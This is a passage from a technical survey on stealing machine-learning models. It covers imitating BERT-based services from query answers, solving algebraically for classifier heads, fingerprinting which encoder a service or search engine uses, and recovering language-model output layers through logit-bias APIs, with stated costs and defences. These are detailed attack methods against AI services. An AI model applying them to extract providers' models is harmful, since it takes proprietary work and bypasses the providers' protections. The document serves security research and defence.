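| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
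| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 |

The BoolQ result is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. On the other tasks the copies were useful, and hiding the probabilities hardly protected the target. Copies trained on Wikipedia text with only the target's labels scored 91.3% on sentiment and 77.1% on MNLI.

Nonsense can work as training data because BERT represents language well before the attack starts. Krishna and colleagues tested this with QANet, a small network without BERT's pretraining. QANet reached 79.5 F1 when it learned from the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, so it had enough capacity for the task. It reached only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. BERT-large's score fell only from 90.6 to 86.1 when the attacker replaced the real training data with Wikipedia queries and the target's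 answers.

The copies learned to do the task better than they learned to imitate the target. A copy trained on random-word questions agreed with its target at only 50.5 F1 on new questions of the same kind. Many of the target's answers to nonsense questions are probably specific to one training run. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random seed, and these agreed with each other at 41.2 F1 on random-word questions. Questions on which the five agreed made better training data for a copy.

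### Does the attacker need the same backbone?

Krishna and colleagues also varied the public model on each side, using Wikipedia queries.

| Target's backbone | Attacker's backbone | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

For either target, the attacker did better with the larger model. The last two rows show most clearly that matching the target's model helps. An attacker with BERT-base copied a BERT-base target better than a BERT-large target, although the larger model would normally be the better teacher.

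A strong model can outperform one that matches the target's architecture. When trained on a BERT-large target's answers, XLNet-large, which is outside the BERT family, reached 89.2 F1, compared with 86.1 for another BERT-large. XLNet also scored higher when trained on the real SQuAD data (92.8 against 90.6), which accounts for much of its lead. Krishna and colleagues concluded that attackers should use the most powerful model they can get and treat matching as secondary. This is another reason to doubt that a shared BERT backbone explains much about the copies of Cohere's encoder.

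Later attacks on BERT services made different assumptions. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) still assumed that the attacker fine-tunes the public BERT. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021) allowed the copy's architecture to differ from the target's and the queries to come from a different distribution than the training data.

### Solving for the head of a frozen encoder

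If the provider froze a public encoder and trained only a one-layer head, the attacker can calculate the head instead of training a copy. Let y be the embedding of an input, with n numbers. The head multiplies y by a matrix A and adds a vector b, which gives one score per class. The API turns the scores into probabilities. Let p_i be the logarithm of the probability of class i, and a_i the row of A for that class. Each p_i equals the class's score minus a term that is the same for all classes, so subtracting one class from another removes that term:

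$$p_i - p_1 = (a_i - a_1)\cdot y + (b_i - b_1)$$

The attacker gets the left side from the API and y from the public encoder. This leaves n + 1 unknowns for each class after the first, so n + 1 queries are enough unless their embeddings make some of the equations redundant. Tramèr and colleagues used the same algebra on logistic regression, with raw features in place of embeddings. The attacker recovers only the differences between the rows of A, but these determine every probability the service returns.

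Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the service labels texts as positive or negative. Its hidden rule for the log-odds of "positive" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "negative") is 2y₁ − y₂ + 0.5. The attacker knows that the rule has the form w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + β, but not the values of w₁, w₂ and β, and sends the service three texts.

| Public embedding | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds | Equation |
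|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.818 | 1.5 | w₁ + w₂ + β = 1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives w₂ = −1. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 2, and then β = 0.5, so the attacker has recovered the whole rule.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, which produces 768-dimensional embeddings. With 769 queries to a sentiment classifier, they built a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. For MNLI, they needed about twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions, because rounding errors make the minimum number of queries unreliable. The attacker can send ordinary sentences, since the method only requires knowing their embeddings.

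However, the targets were not very accurate. The frozen BERT-base classifier scored 75% on sentiment and 43% on MNLI, where guessing among the three classes gives about 33%. Fine-tuning the whole network raised these scores to 91% and 83%, so a provider using BERT had good reason not to freeze it.

Better encoders weaken that reason. In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings. Their classifiers reached 98.1% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 94.7% on photographs of food. They had three layers, so the linear equations would not recover them directly, but a provider could use a classifier with only one layer.

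A company that builds a classifier on a paid embedding API can't change the encoder, so an attacker who can buy the same embeddings is in the same position as one who has downloaded a public encoder. If the classifier is a one-layer head on text-embedding-3-large, 3,073 queries to the company and 3,073 to OpenAI would in principle be enough to recover the head, but not OpenAI's encoder.

The same algebra would apply to a provider that sold embeddings made by multiplying a frozen public encoder's output by a private matrix. Scaling the vectors to length 1 would hide their original lengths, but the ratios between coordinates would still give linear equations that generally determine the matrix up to a constant factor.

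### How fine-tuning breaks the equations

If the provider also fine-tuned the encoder, the head receives different embeddings from those the public model produces. Suppose the hidden rule is still 2y₁ − y₂ + 0.5, but fine-tuning has changed the embeddings of the three texts.

| Public embedding | Actual embedding | Log-odds from the API |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.1) | 2.8 |
| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.2 |
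| (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.9 |

The attacker solves the equations with the public embeddings and gets 1.1y₁ − 1.9y₂ + 1.7. This rule is wrong, but it fits all three answers exactly. Fine-tuning happened to leave a fourth text in place at (−1, 0). Its true log-odds are −1.5, but the attacker's rule gives 0.6, so it predicts the wrong label. With more queries, the equations become inconsistent, and the attacker has to use the rule with the smallest total squared error.

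Not every change to the encoder does damage. If fine-tuning turned each public embedding y into y + My + c, with one fixed matrix M and vector c, the score would be

$$A(y + My + c) + b = A(I+M)\,y + (Ac + b)$$

This is still linear in y. The attacker would recover A(I + M) instead of A, and the copy's outputs would be exactly right even though its weights were wrong. Only the part of the change that isn't linear in y causes errors.

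For the fully fine-tuned BERT-base sentiment classifier, the copy recovered from the equations agreed with the target on 83% of inputs after 1,821 queries. On MNLI, agreement was 44% after 3,456 queries, not far above chance. Agreement fell as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues increased the encoder's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,536 queries to the sentiment classifier, agreement on task sentences was 81% when the queries were also task sentences and 63% when they were random strings.

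They then combined the equations with the attack by Krishna and colleagues. The attacker first fine-tunes the public model on the target's answers, so that it approximates the hidden encoder better, and then uses the fine-tuned model's embeddings and the same answers to solve for a new head.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried this on six language models and three tasks, with a tenth as many queries as the target had training examples. Replacing the head raised the copy's accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and 3 points at most. With smaller budgets of 1,024 or 1,536 queries, it often made the copy worse. For example, the accuracy of a copy of a RoBERTa news classifier fell from 90.1% to 81.1%. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned copy of the encoder was still too inaccurate for the equations to help.

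### Testing which encoder a service uses

An attacker who doesn't know the backbone can try to identify it. Fu and colleagues designed a test for services that put a private classifier on a frozen encoder. The attacker can query the service and has a list of candidate encoders, which may be closed models behind embedding APIs.

The test uses pairs of images that one encoder embeds similarly but others do not. Starting from random noise, the attacker alters an image until candidate A gives it nearly the same embedding as a photograph. The attacker then sends both images to the service. If the service uses A, its classifier receives almost the same vector twice and will usually return the same label. If it uses another encoder, the noise image's embedding is probably very different from the photograph's, and the labels match only by chance.

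Fu and colleagues used ten photographs and made five noise images for each photograph and candidate. They altered the images using gradients estimated from queries, as the data-free attacks do. This took a million queries to each candidate encoder, which would cost about $100 per candidate at the prices of commercial image encoders. With six candidates, the service has to label only 310 images.

Each candidate's score is the share of its 50 noise images that get the same label as their photograph. Fu and colleagues then converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lay above the average for all candidates. If exactly one candidate had a z-score above 1.7, the test returned that candidate. Otherwise it returned "none".

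The evaluation covered 18 image classifiers built from six encoders and three tasks. The test identified the right encoder for 16 of them and returned "none" for the other two, both of which classified house numbers. Some results were clear, such as the one for a CIFAR10 service built on a ResNet-34, where the right candidate scored 52% and no other scored more than 2%.

Other results were much weaker than their z-scores suggest. For the food classifier built on CLIP, one of CLIP's 50 images matched, and none of the other candidates' images did. CLIP's z-score was 2.04, the same as if all 50 had matched. When all the other candidates have equal scores, the top candidate's z-score is (N − 1)/√N, where N is the number of candidates, regardless of the size of its lead. This is also the highest possible z-score. It is 2.04 for six candidates, 1.79 for five and 1.5 for four, so with four candidates,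 no candidate could ever pass the test.

### When the true encoder is not on the list

The test can name a wrong encoder when the right one is missing from the list, although the paper's introduction claims it never does. When Fu and colleagues removed the true encoder from the list for each of the six CIFAR10 services, the test named a wrong one in one case. That service used a ResNet-34, and according to the published scores, the test would have picked a ResNet-50 because of a single matching image.

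They ran this check only on CIFAR10, but the published scores allow the same calculation for the other two tasks. That calculation gives one more error among the 12 services. For the food classifier built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50, the test would select Microsoft's ResNet-50, with a z-score of 1.73. Requiring at least five matching images would prevent both errors but also discard three of the 16 correct identifications.

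The test also worked on LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images. Fu and colleagues asked LLaVA to rate how similar two images were, instead of comparing labels. The test correctly identified LLaVA's encoder among seven CLIP-type encoders, with an average rating of 0.73 against 0.66 for the next best. When they removed the right encoder, the test returned "none".

These experiments covered only image encoders, and the classification services all kept their encoder frozen. Fine-tuning would change the embeddings of the noise images, perhaps enough to make the test fail. For text encoders, the inputs would have to be made differently, because an attacker can't change a word by a small amount.

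### What the encoder's name is worth

Fu and colleagues then copied three services built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50. They sent each service 50,000 ImageNet images and trained a small classifier on its answers, using either the same ResNet-50 or CLIP as the encoder. As a baseline, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The table gives accuracy and then fidelity, measured here on labels.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Right encoder | CLIP | From scratch |
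|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 91.9 | 91.5 / 98.2 | 77.4 / 73.7 | 19.4 / 19.4 |
| House numbers | 67.2 | 55.8 / 62.0 | 8.6 / 8.2 | 14.5 / 14.3 |
| Food | 68.7 | 62.6 / 76.4 | 29.6 / 24.1 | 2.4 / 2.5 |

The copy built on CLIP was much worse than the one built on the ResNet-50, although classifiers trained on the real labels did better with CLIP on all three tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding by Krishna and colleagues that a stronger model matters more than a matching one. The likely explanation is that their attacker fine-tuned the whole network, while the attacker here trained only the classifier. Some setting of that classifier reproduces the target exactly if the encoder is the one the target uses, but with CLIP the classifier has to approximate the target's decisions from different, fixed features. The comparison with training from scratch is less informative, because a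 model that scores 19% on CIFAR10 is a very weak baseline.

### Identifying the encoder behind a search engine

In July 2026, *Embedding Inference Attack* applied the same idea to search. The attacker sends a query and sees only which three or five documents come back, without their order or similarity scores. The attack assumes that the document collection is public and that the true encoder is among the candidates.

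The attacker embeds the collection with every candidate model and runs the same search locally. The attacker eliminates any candidate that returns a different set of documents, and sends more queries until one remains. If the search engine returns documents {4, 9, 17}, the attacker keeps a candidate that returns {9, 4, 17}, because order doesn't matter, and eliminates one that returns {4, 9, 23}.

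The main experiment used 13 open encoders, about 7,400 MS MARCO passages and 7,433 questions written by a language model. When the search returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions could each separate all the models, and 4,547 could when it returned five. An attacker picking questions at random would therefore need about six attempts on average to find such a question with three documents, and fewer than two with five. Less informative questions also help, since each can eliminate some of the candidates. The paper reports the number of questions that separate all the models and the number an attack needs, which was usually small, but it does not report identification accuracy.

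Meaningless queries worked even better. All 11 strings of random characters separated the models, as did all 11 short instructions such as "Short answer only". Good encoders tend to agree on the best passages for a sensible question, but a random string has no good match, so its nearest passages probably depend on each encoder's peculiarities. The attack still worked after a chatbot was added to write answers from the retrieved documents. The chatbot refused to respond to random characters, but the software still displayed the documents.

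Requiring a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 made all the random strings and instructions useless and reduced the number of separating questions from 1,249 to 580. But one setting doesn't suit every encoder. With LaBSE, a multilingual model, the same minimum reduced the share of relevant passages found in the first 1,000 results from 54% to 15%.

When the search engine used a reranker and the candidates did not, the number of separating questions rose to 1,860, which the paper counts as an improvement for the attacker. But the experiment compared each search engine only with the other 12 encoders. A reranker changes which documents come back, so the true encoder without a reranker would often return a different set too, and an attacker who didn't know about the reranker could rule out the correct encoder.

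Differences in how the search engine splits its documents could cause the same mistake, and the paper did not vary this. An attacker could tolerate some mismatches and choose the candidate with the most overlap over many queries, but this would make it harder to tell when the true encoder is missing from the list, since there is always a best match.

The paper leaves closed encoders from companies such as OpenAI and Google to future work, although embedding 7,400 passages of 100 tokens with OpenAI's large model costs only about ten cents. An attacker who identifies a search engine's encoder can download it if it is open. If it is closed, the attacker learns only its name, but can still buy embeddings from the same provider or try to copy the model.

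### A public text encoder and a hidden graph encoder

Some systems pair the hidden encoder with a separate public one. GraphCLIP, which Xu and colleagues attacked, has one encoder for graph nodes and another for text. Its developers froze a public text encoder and trained only the graph encoder, so that each node's vector would be close to the vector of a written summary of that node. To classify a paper in a citation graph, the system embeds phrases such as "a paper about deep learning" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the node's.

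The frozen text encoder fixes the orientation of the embedding space. Rotating GraphCLIP's node vectors would misalign them with the label phrases, whereas rotating all of SimCLR's embeddings need not change its training loss. A copy with the right geometry but the wrong orientation would be useless for this kind of classification, so the attacker has to reproduce the vectors themselves, which is what plain regression trains the copy to do.

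Regression is also enough if the errors are small. The label phrases' vectors are exact, so only the node's vector adds error. If all vectors have length 1 and the copy's node vector is off by a distance of 0.05, a node that scores 0.60 for its best label and 0.45 for the next keeps its label.

The attacker gains the most from not needing summaries of graph nodes. These are scarce, unlike captioned photographs, and the model's owner often has to generate them. Someone building a rival to GraphCLIP from scratch would need their own set, but the attacker needs only public graphs to use as queries, because the target's vectors already reflect what its graph encoder learned from the summaries.

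Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the same text encoder as the target. An attacker who was unsure which encoder that was could request vectors for some nodes with known labels and check which candidate encoder classifies them correctly. A wrong encoder should do no better than chance, because GraphCLIP's training would not have aligned its vectors with the node vectors.

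## Recovering weights by algebra

A copied encoder can return almost the same vectors as its target without sharing any of its weights. Tamber and colleagues imitated OpenAI's encoder with BERT, and an attacker would learn nothing about the layers of OpenAI's network from the copy's weights. To recover the target's own weights, an attacker has to treat them as unknowns in a set of equations and solve for them. Researchers have done this for one layer of a few commercial language models and for every layer of some small experimental networks.

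### Weights that the outputs leave open

The reordering and rescaling symmetries of ReLU neurons leave some weights undetermined however many queries the attacker sends. A larger freedom exists wherever a matrix W multiplies a hidden vector g, the list of h numbers that the earlier layers produce. For any invertible h × h matrix S,

$$Wg = (WS^{-1})(Sg)$$

If the earlier layers can be rewritten to produce Sg, the network with the matrix WS⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

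Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that transformers, the networks behind current language models and most text encoders, can be rewritten this way. If the network has no normalisation layers, any invertible S works. Normalisation layers rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length, so the proof for networks with these layers uses only rotations and reflections, restricted further for the type called LayerNorm. For a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, the choice of rotation alone leaves 523,776 numbers undetermined.

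### The last layer of a language model

A language model multiplies its final hidden vector by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. W has far more rows than columns. LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

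Every list of logits is therefore a linear combination of the h columns of W, so even the lists from ten thousand prompts all lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Their rank, which is the number of independent directions among them, equals h if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

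| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

In every row, the third logit equals the second minus the first. The third response adds no new direction, so the attacker concludes that h = 2. The attacker can then replace W with the first two columns of logits, which equal WG, where the columns of G are the secret hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). The hidden vectors for the three prompts then become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Because WG and these vectors reproduce all 15 logits, the attacker can't tell W from WG using the outputs.

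Real responses contain rounding errors, so no response is an exact combination of the others. The attacker uses a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix Q of all responses as

$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and the singular values in Σ measure how far the responses spread along each one. In the example, the singular values are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Rounding would make the third small instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop and counts the values before it. The columns of UΣ that correspond to those values give W up to a change of basis.

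Carlini and colleagues tested this attack on six open models and recovered the hidden dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because 11 of its directions are so weak that they disappear at the model's default precision. The attack measures the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than it has.

### From five probabilities to a full list of logits

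No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these two features were enough to recover all the logits.

The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the model's own first choice, R. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes the term they share, as it did for the head of a frozen encoder:

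$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Here z is a logit without the bias and y is a log-probability that the API returns. The attacker needs only these differences. Each query reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension h takes fewer queries, since the logits of slightly more than h tokens are enough.

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They chose not to extract the last three matrices, so the costs for those are estimates.

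| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked for the two GPT-3.5 figures to stay secret. Extracting the matrices of ada and babbage cost $16 in total, and the extracted matrices closely matched the real ones after the best change of basis. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version. The chat version would have cost four times as much.

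After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack by itself, because an attacker who can set the logit bias can raise a token's bias until it overtakes the top-ranked token. The bias at that point reveals the difference between the two logits. The best version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were visible. Removing the logit bias would stop all the attacks in the paper, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Another proposed defence disguises the hidden dimension by adding random coordinates to the hidden vector, which made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions.

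Storing the weights at lower precision did not protect the dimension. The attack found the same value for a LLaMA model with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Low precision might even help an attacker, since only one change of basis should turn the recovered matrix into one whose entries are all values the low-precision format allows. Finding that change of basis is NP-hard in general, and Carlini and colleagues left it as an open problem.

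### Narrowing the answer to a rotation

Normalisation gives the attacker another equation. If all hidden vectors have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's shape shows how W stretches each direction, so the attacker can recover W up to a rotation or reflection.

Fitting an ellipsoid takes far more data than finding a rank. With h = 1,024, it needs more than 525,000 complete lists of logits, while finding the rank needs slightly over 1,024. The computing time can grow with the sixth power of h. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, and considered it impractical for large ones.

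Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, restates both attacks in geometric terms and checks them on a toy model with h = 64, calling the work "not a new attack". Khilar recovered the toy matrix up to a rotation, with an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. When Khilar added random noise to the logits, the error in the matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack found the right dimension even with noise as large as the logits themselves. A provider that adds noise could therefore make the recovered matrix less accurate and still reveal the width of its model. The dimension may be easier to hide in real networks, since GPT-2 Small lost 11 directions to ordinary rounding.

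### What the rank of embeddings reveals

In the simplest design, an embedding API returns the hidden vector, or an average of the hidden vectors for all tokens. An encoder built this way on BERT base returns 768 numbers, and a large collection of its embeddings normally has rank 768, which the customer already knew from the length of the vectors. Rank adds information only when the output is longer than the hidden vector.

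The argument for that case is derived from the algebra above, not taken from a published result. Suppose an encoder computes a hidden vector y of 768 numbers and widens it to 3,072 with a matrix A, so that the embedding is e = Ay. Every embedding is then a linear combination of A's 768 columns, so the embeddings span at most 768 dimensions. If the layer also adds a fixed bias vector b, the limit is 769.

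Scaling each embedding to length 1 doesn't raise the limit, because multiplying a vector by a positive number keeps it in the same 768- or 769-dimensional space. An attacker could embed 10,000 varied texts of 100 tokens for about 13 cents at the price of OpenAI's large model, then run a singular value decomposition and look for the drop in the singular values. The BERT-base copies of OpenAI's encoder have this form without a bias, so their limit is 768 regardless of the rank of OpenAI's own vectors.

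The derivation assumes that the scaling is the only non-linear step after the matrix. A non-linear function applied to each coordinate, such as tanh, would generally raise the rank to 3,072. Averaging over tokens does not raise the rank, because an average of vectors stays in the space they span. Truncated vectors still reveal the limit if they keep more than 769 coordinates.

The method also assumes that rounding errors are small compared with the weakest real direction. Rounding disturbs all 3,072 coordinates, so the exact rank of the rounded vectors is usually 3,072, and the attacker has to rely on the drop in singular values instead. Suppose the API rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 1/128. For 10,000 vectors of length 1, independent rounding errors would produce singular values up to about 0.35. If the 768 real directions had equal variance, each would have a singular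 value of about 3.6, and the drop would be easy to see. But directions with less than a hundredth of the average variance would be indistinguishable from rounding error.

A clear drop at 768 would show that the hidden vector has at least 768 numbers. The rank gives only a minimum because the encoder could have a wider hidden vector and leave some directions unused, as GPT-2 Small does. This minimum would still help an attacker rule out candidate backbones that are too narrow.

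The attacker would also learn which 768-dimensional space the embeddings occupy, and so would know A up to a change of basis. The ellipsoid method couldn't narrow down A any further if the API scales its vectors to length 1, because the scaling turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere and removes the information about how A stretches each direction.

### One layer further down

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer. Khilar studied this difficulty using a toy network in which an 8-dimensional input passes through a block of 32 tanh neurons. The network adds the block's output to the input, then normalises the result to give a hidden vector of 64 numbers.

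The hidden vectors in this network span 40 dimensions, 8 from the input and 32 from the block, but near any single point they vary in only 7 or 8 directions. Similarly, a circle spans two dimensions but is one-dimensional near any point. An attacker can infer from the gap between 40 and 8 that a non-linear block has curved a lower-dimensional input. The last-layer attack alone would not reveal this.

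Detecting the block is much easier than recovering its weights. The block's first matrix has 2,048 weights, but 1,792 of its degrees of freedom have no effect on any output because the input stays within 8 dimensions. Khilar also added a pair of neurons that cancel each other, which changed the block's size but not its outputs.

Khilar concludes that attackers can't recover weights below the last layer because they lack information, not because they lack a technique. The toy model supports this only in part. The share of hidden weights is large because of the choice of an 8-dimensional input, and it would fall to zero if the input used all 64 dimensions. The analysis also assumes the attacker has only the set of possible hidden vectors, whereas a real attacker knows which prompt produced which response. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic networks open.

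### Learning an attention head from short sequences

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, showed that an attacker can recover a single attention head exactly if it can be queried on its own. Their model takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N, each with d numbers, and returns one number:

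$$f(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot v),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{x_i^{\top}Wx_N}}{\sum_{j}e^{x_j^{\top}Wx_N}}$$

The secret parameters are the vector v and the d × d matrix W. In a transformer, W is the product of the key and query matrices, which affect the outputs only through that product. By the theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm recovers v and W exactly with O(d²) queries if v is not zero. The algorithm in the proof uses d queries for v and d² for W.

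The attack works because short sequences simplify the attention formula. When the input is a single vector x, the attention weight is always 1 and the output is x·v, so d such queries give v. With two vectors, the attention weights depend only on the difference between two scores, which the attacker can calculate from the output.

Take d = 1, v = 2 and W = 3. Sending the one-item sequence (1) returns 2, which is v. Sending (2, 1) returns 3.905. If α is the weight on the first item, the output equals 4α + 2(1 − α), so α is about 0.9525. The logarithm of α/(1 − α) is 3, which is W.

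Rounding can ruin this calculation. If W were 10, the second query would return 3.9999, and an API that rounds to two decimals would return 4.00. The attacker would then compute α = 1 and an infinite W. The sequence (1.1, 1) avoids this because its scores differ by only 1. The rounded answer is 2.15, which gives a W of about 11. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that suitably scaled queries work in general with inexact answers, provided W and v satisfy certain bounds. The permitted error shrinks as d grows.

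For a model with d = 4,096, the exact algorithm takes about 16.8 million queries. Attention heads usually have a smaller inner dimension r, often 128, which limits the rank of W. A second algorithm uses this low rank to recover W in O(rd) queries, or about 524,000 up to a constant factor.

The method also extends to a head followed by a small ReLU network without biases. Reversing the sign of every input leaves the attention weights unchanged, and max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u. Subtracting the model's output for −X from its output for X therefore removes the ReLU and leaves a plain attention head. The attacker still needs a separate algorithm to learn the ReLU network.

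Real transformers use many heads in parallel, whose parameters are not always identifiable. In the special case where two heads have the same W, for example, the output depends only on the sum of their v vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the parameters are identifiable, up to the order of the heads, when the heads occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies the multi-head case.

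### Exact extraction of ReLU networks

Attacks have recovered weights most completely from networks made only of linear layers and ReLU neurons. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which creates a kink in the graph. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) divides the attack into finding the kinks, recovering each neuron's weights up to scale, and determining their sign.

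A simple example is a network with one neuron, f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). An attacker who increases x₁ while keeping x₂ at 0 finds a kink at x₁ = 0.5. By making tiny changes to the input, the attacker measures a gradient of (0, 0) on one side of the kink and (6, −3) on the other. The difference between the gradients shows that the second weight is −½ times the first, and the kink's position shows that the bias is also −½ times the first weight. The overall scale is one of the symmetries, so the attacker can choose it freely.

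The sign of a neuron's weights is harder to recover in a network with many neurons. Since max(0, u) = u + max(0, −u), neurons with inputs u and −u produce the same kink and differ only by the linear term u, which other neurons can supply. The attacker has to determine which side of the kink the neuron is active on before using this layer to analyse the next one.

Jagielski and colleagues extracted two-layer networks by estimating gradients from ordinary outputs. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated extraction as codebreaking and extended it to deeper networks. They reported that their attack produced models 2²⁰ (about a million) times more precise than earlier attacks did, with 100 times fewer queries. Their search for the weights' signs took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later found a polynomial-time method and, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated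 Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), extracted a network with 1.2 million parameters.

Newer attacks need less information. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only the target's predicted labels. Its attack extracted image classifiers with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the signs from labels, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) covers the case where the attacker doesn't know the network's design.

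Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, studied networks that return a whole vector, as an encoder does. When one neuron switches on or off, the gradients of all outputs change in the same direction by different amounts. Each output's change is a separate noisy measurement of that neuron's weights, and a singular value decomposition combines these measurements without extra queries. They tested the method on ReLU networks with unscaled outputs. If an API scales its vectors to length 1, the function is no longer linear between the points where neurons switch, so the method would need changes.

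### Why these attacks stop short of production transformers

The last-layer attack worked on commercial models because it needs only one linear layer and ordinary text prompts. The attacks on whole ReLU networks depend on four conditions that production transformers do not meet.

Transformers are not piecewise linear, because attention and normalisation make their outputs curve everywhere and most of their feed-forward layers use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Researchers have begun to relax the requirement of piecewise linearity for parts of a transformer. The GLU paper covers a type of feed-forward block common in language models, but only when the attacker can query the block in isolation. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) covers smooth feed-forward networks.

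Measuring gradients through tiny input changes also requires precise outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and rules them out for its larger image networks, which use 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit number has only about three significant digits, so a change of one part in 10,000 is lost to rounding. Abad and colleagues tested their method at 64, 32 and 16 bits, and its improvement over the single-output approach was clearest at 32 bits.

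Text encoders are also harder to attack because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The attention theorem has the same limitation, since it assumes the attacker can send any vectors. Image encoders are somewhat more exposed because pixels have 256 levels, which allow finer changes. ResNet encoders also use ReLU, which makes them piecewise linear apart from any final scaling, but they have far more weights than the networks in these experiments.

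Size is the remaining obstacle. BERT base has about 90 times as many weights as the 1.2-million-parameter network, and Cohere's Embed 5 Pro has about 2,000 times as many. Depth also makes extraction difficult, even in small networks. The attack in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) had privileged access to the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest test network, it recovered no neurons when the network used ordinary ReLU and 51 to 57 when the network used Leaky ReLU, a variant that never switches off completely.

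## Matching two embedding spaces without copying the encoder

An attacker can also leave both networks unchanged and learn a translation T from the embedding space of an open encoder g to that of the target f. If T(g(x)) is close to f(x) for any text x, the attacker can embed a search query with g, translate the vector and use it to search an index built with f. A translation in the opposite direction maps the target's vectors into the space of g, where the attacker already has tools for interpreting them.

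### Does translation count as stealing?

A perfect translation would reach the "same vectors" grade, because applying T to the output of g would return the same vectors as the API. Real translations only approximate this. If T is a rotation or reflection, it can align the open encoder's vectors with the target's, but the similarities between the translated vectors remain those of the open encoder.

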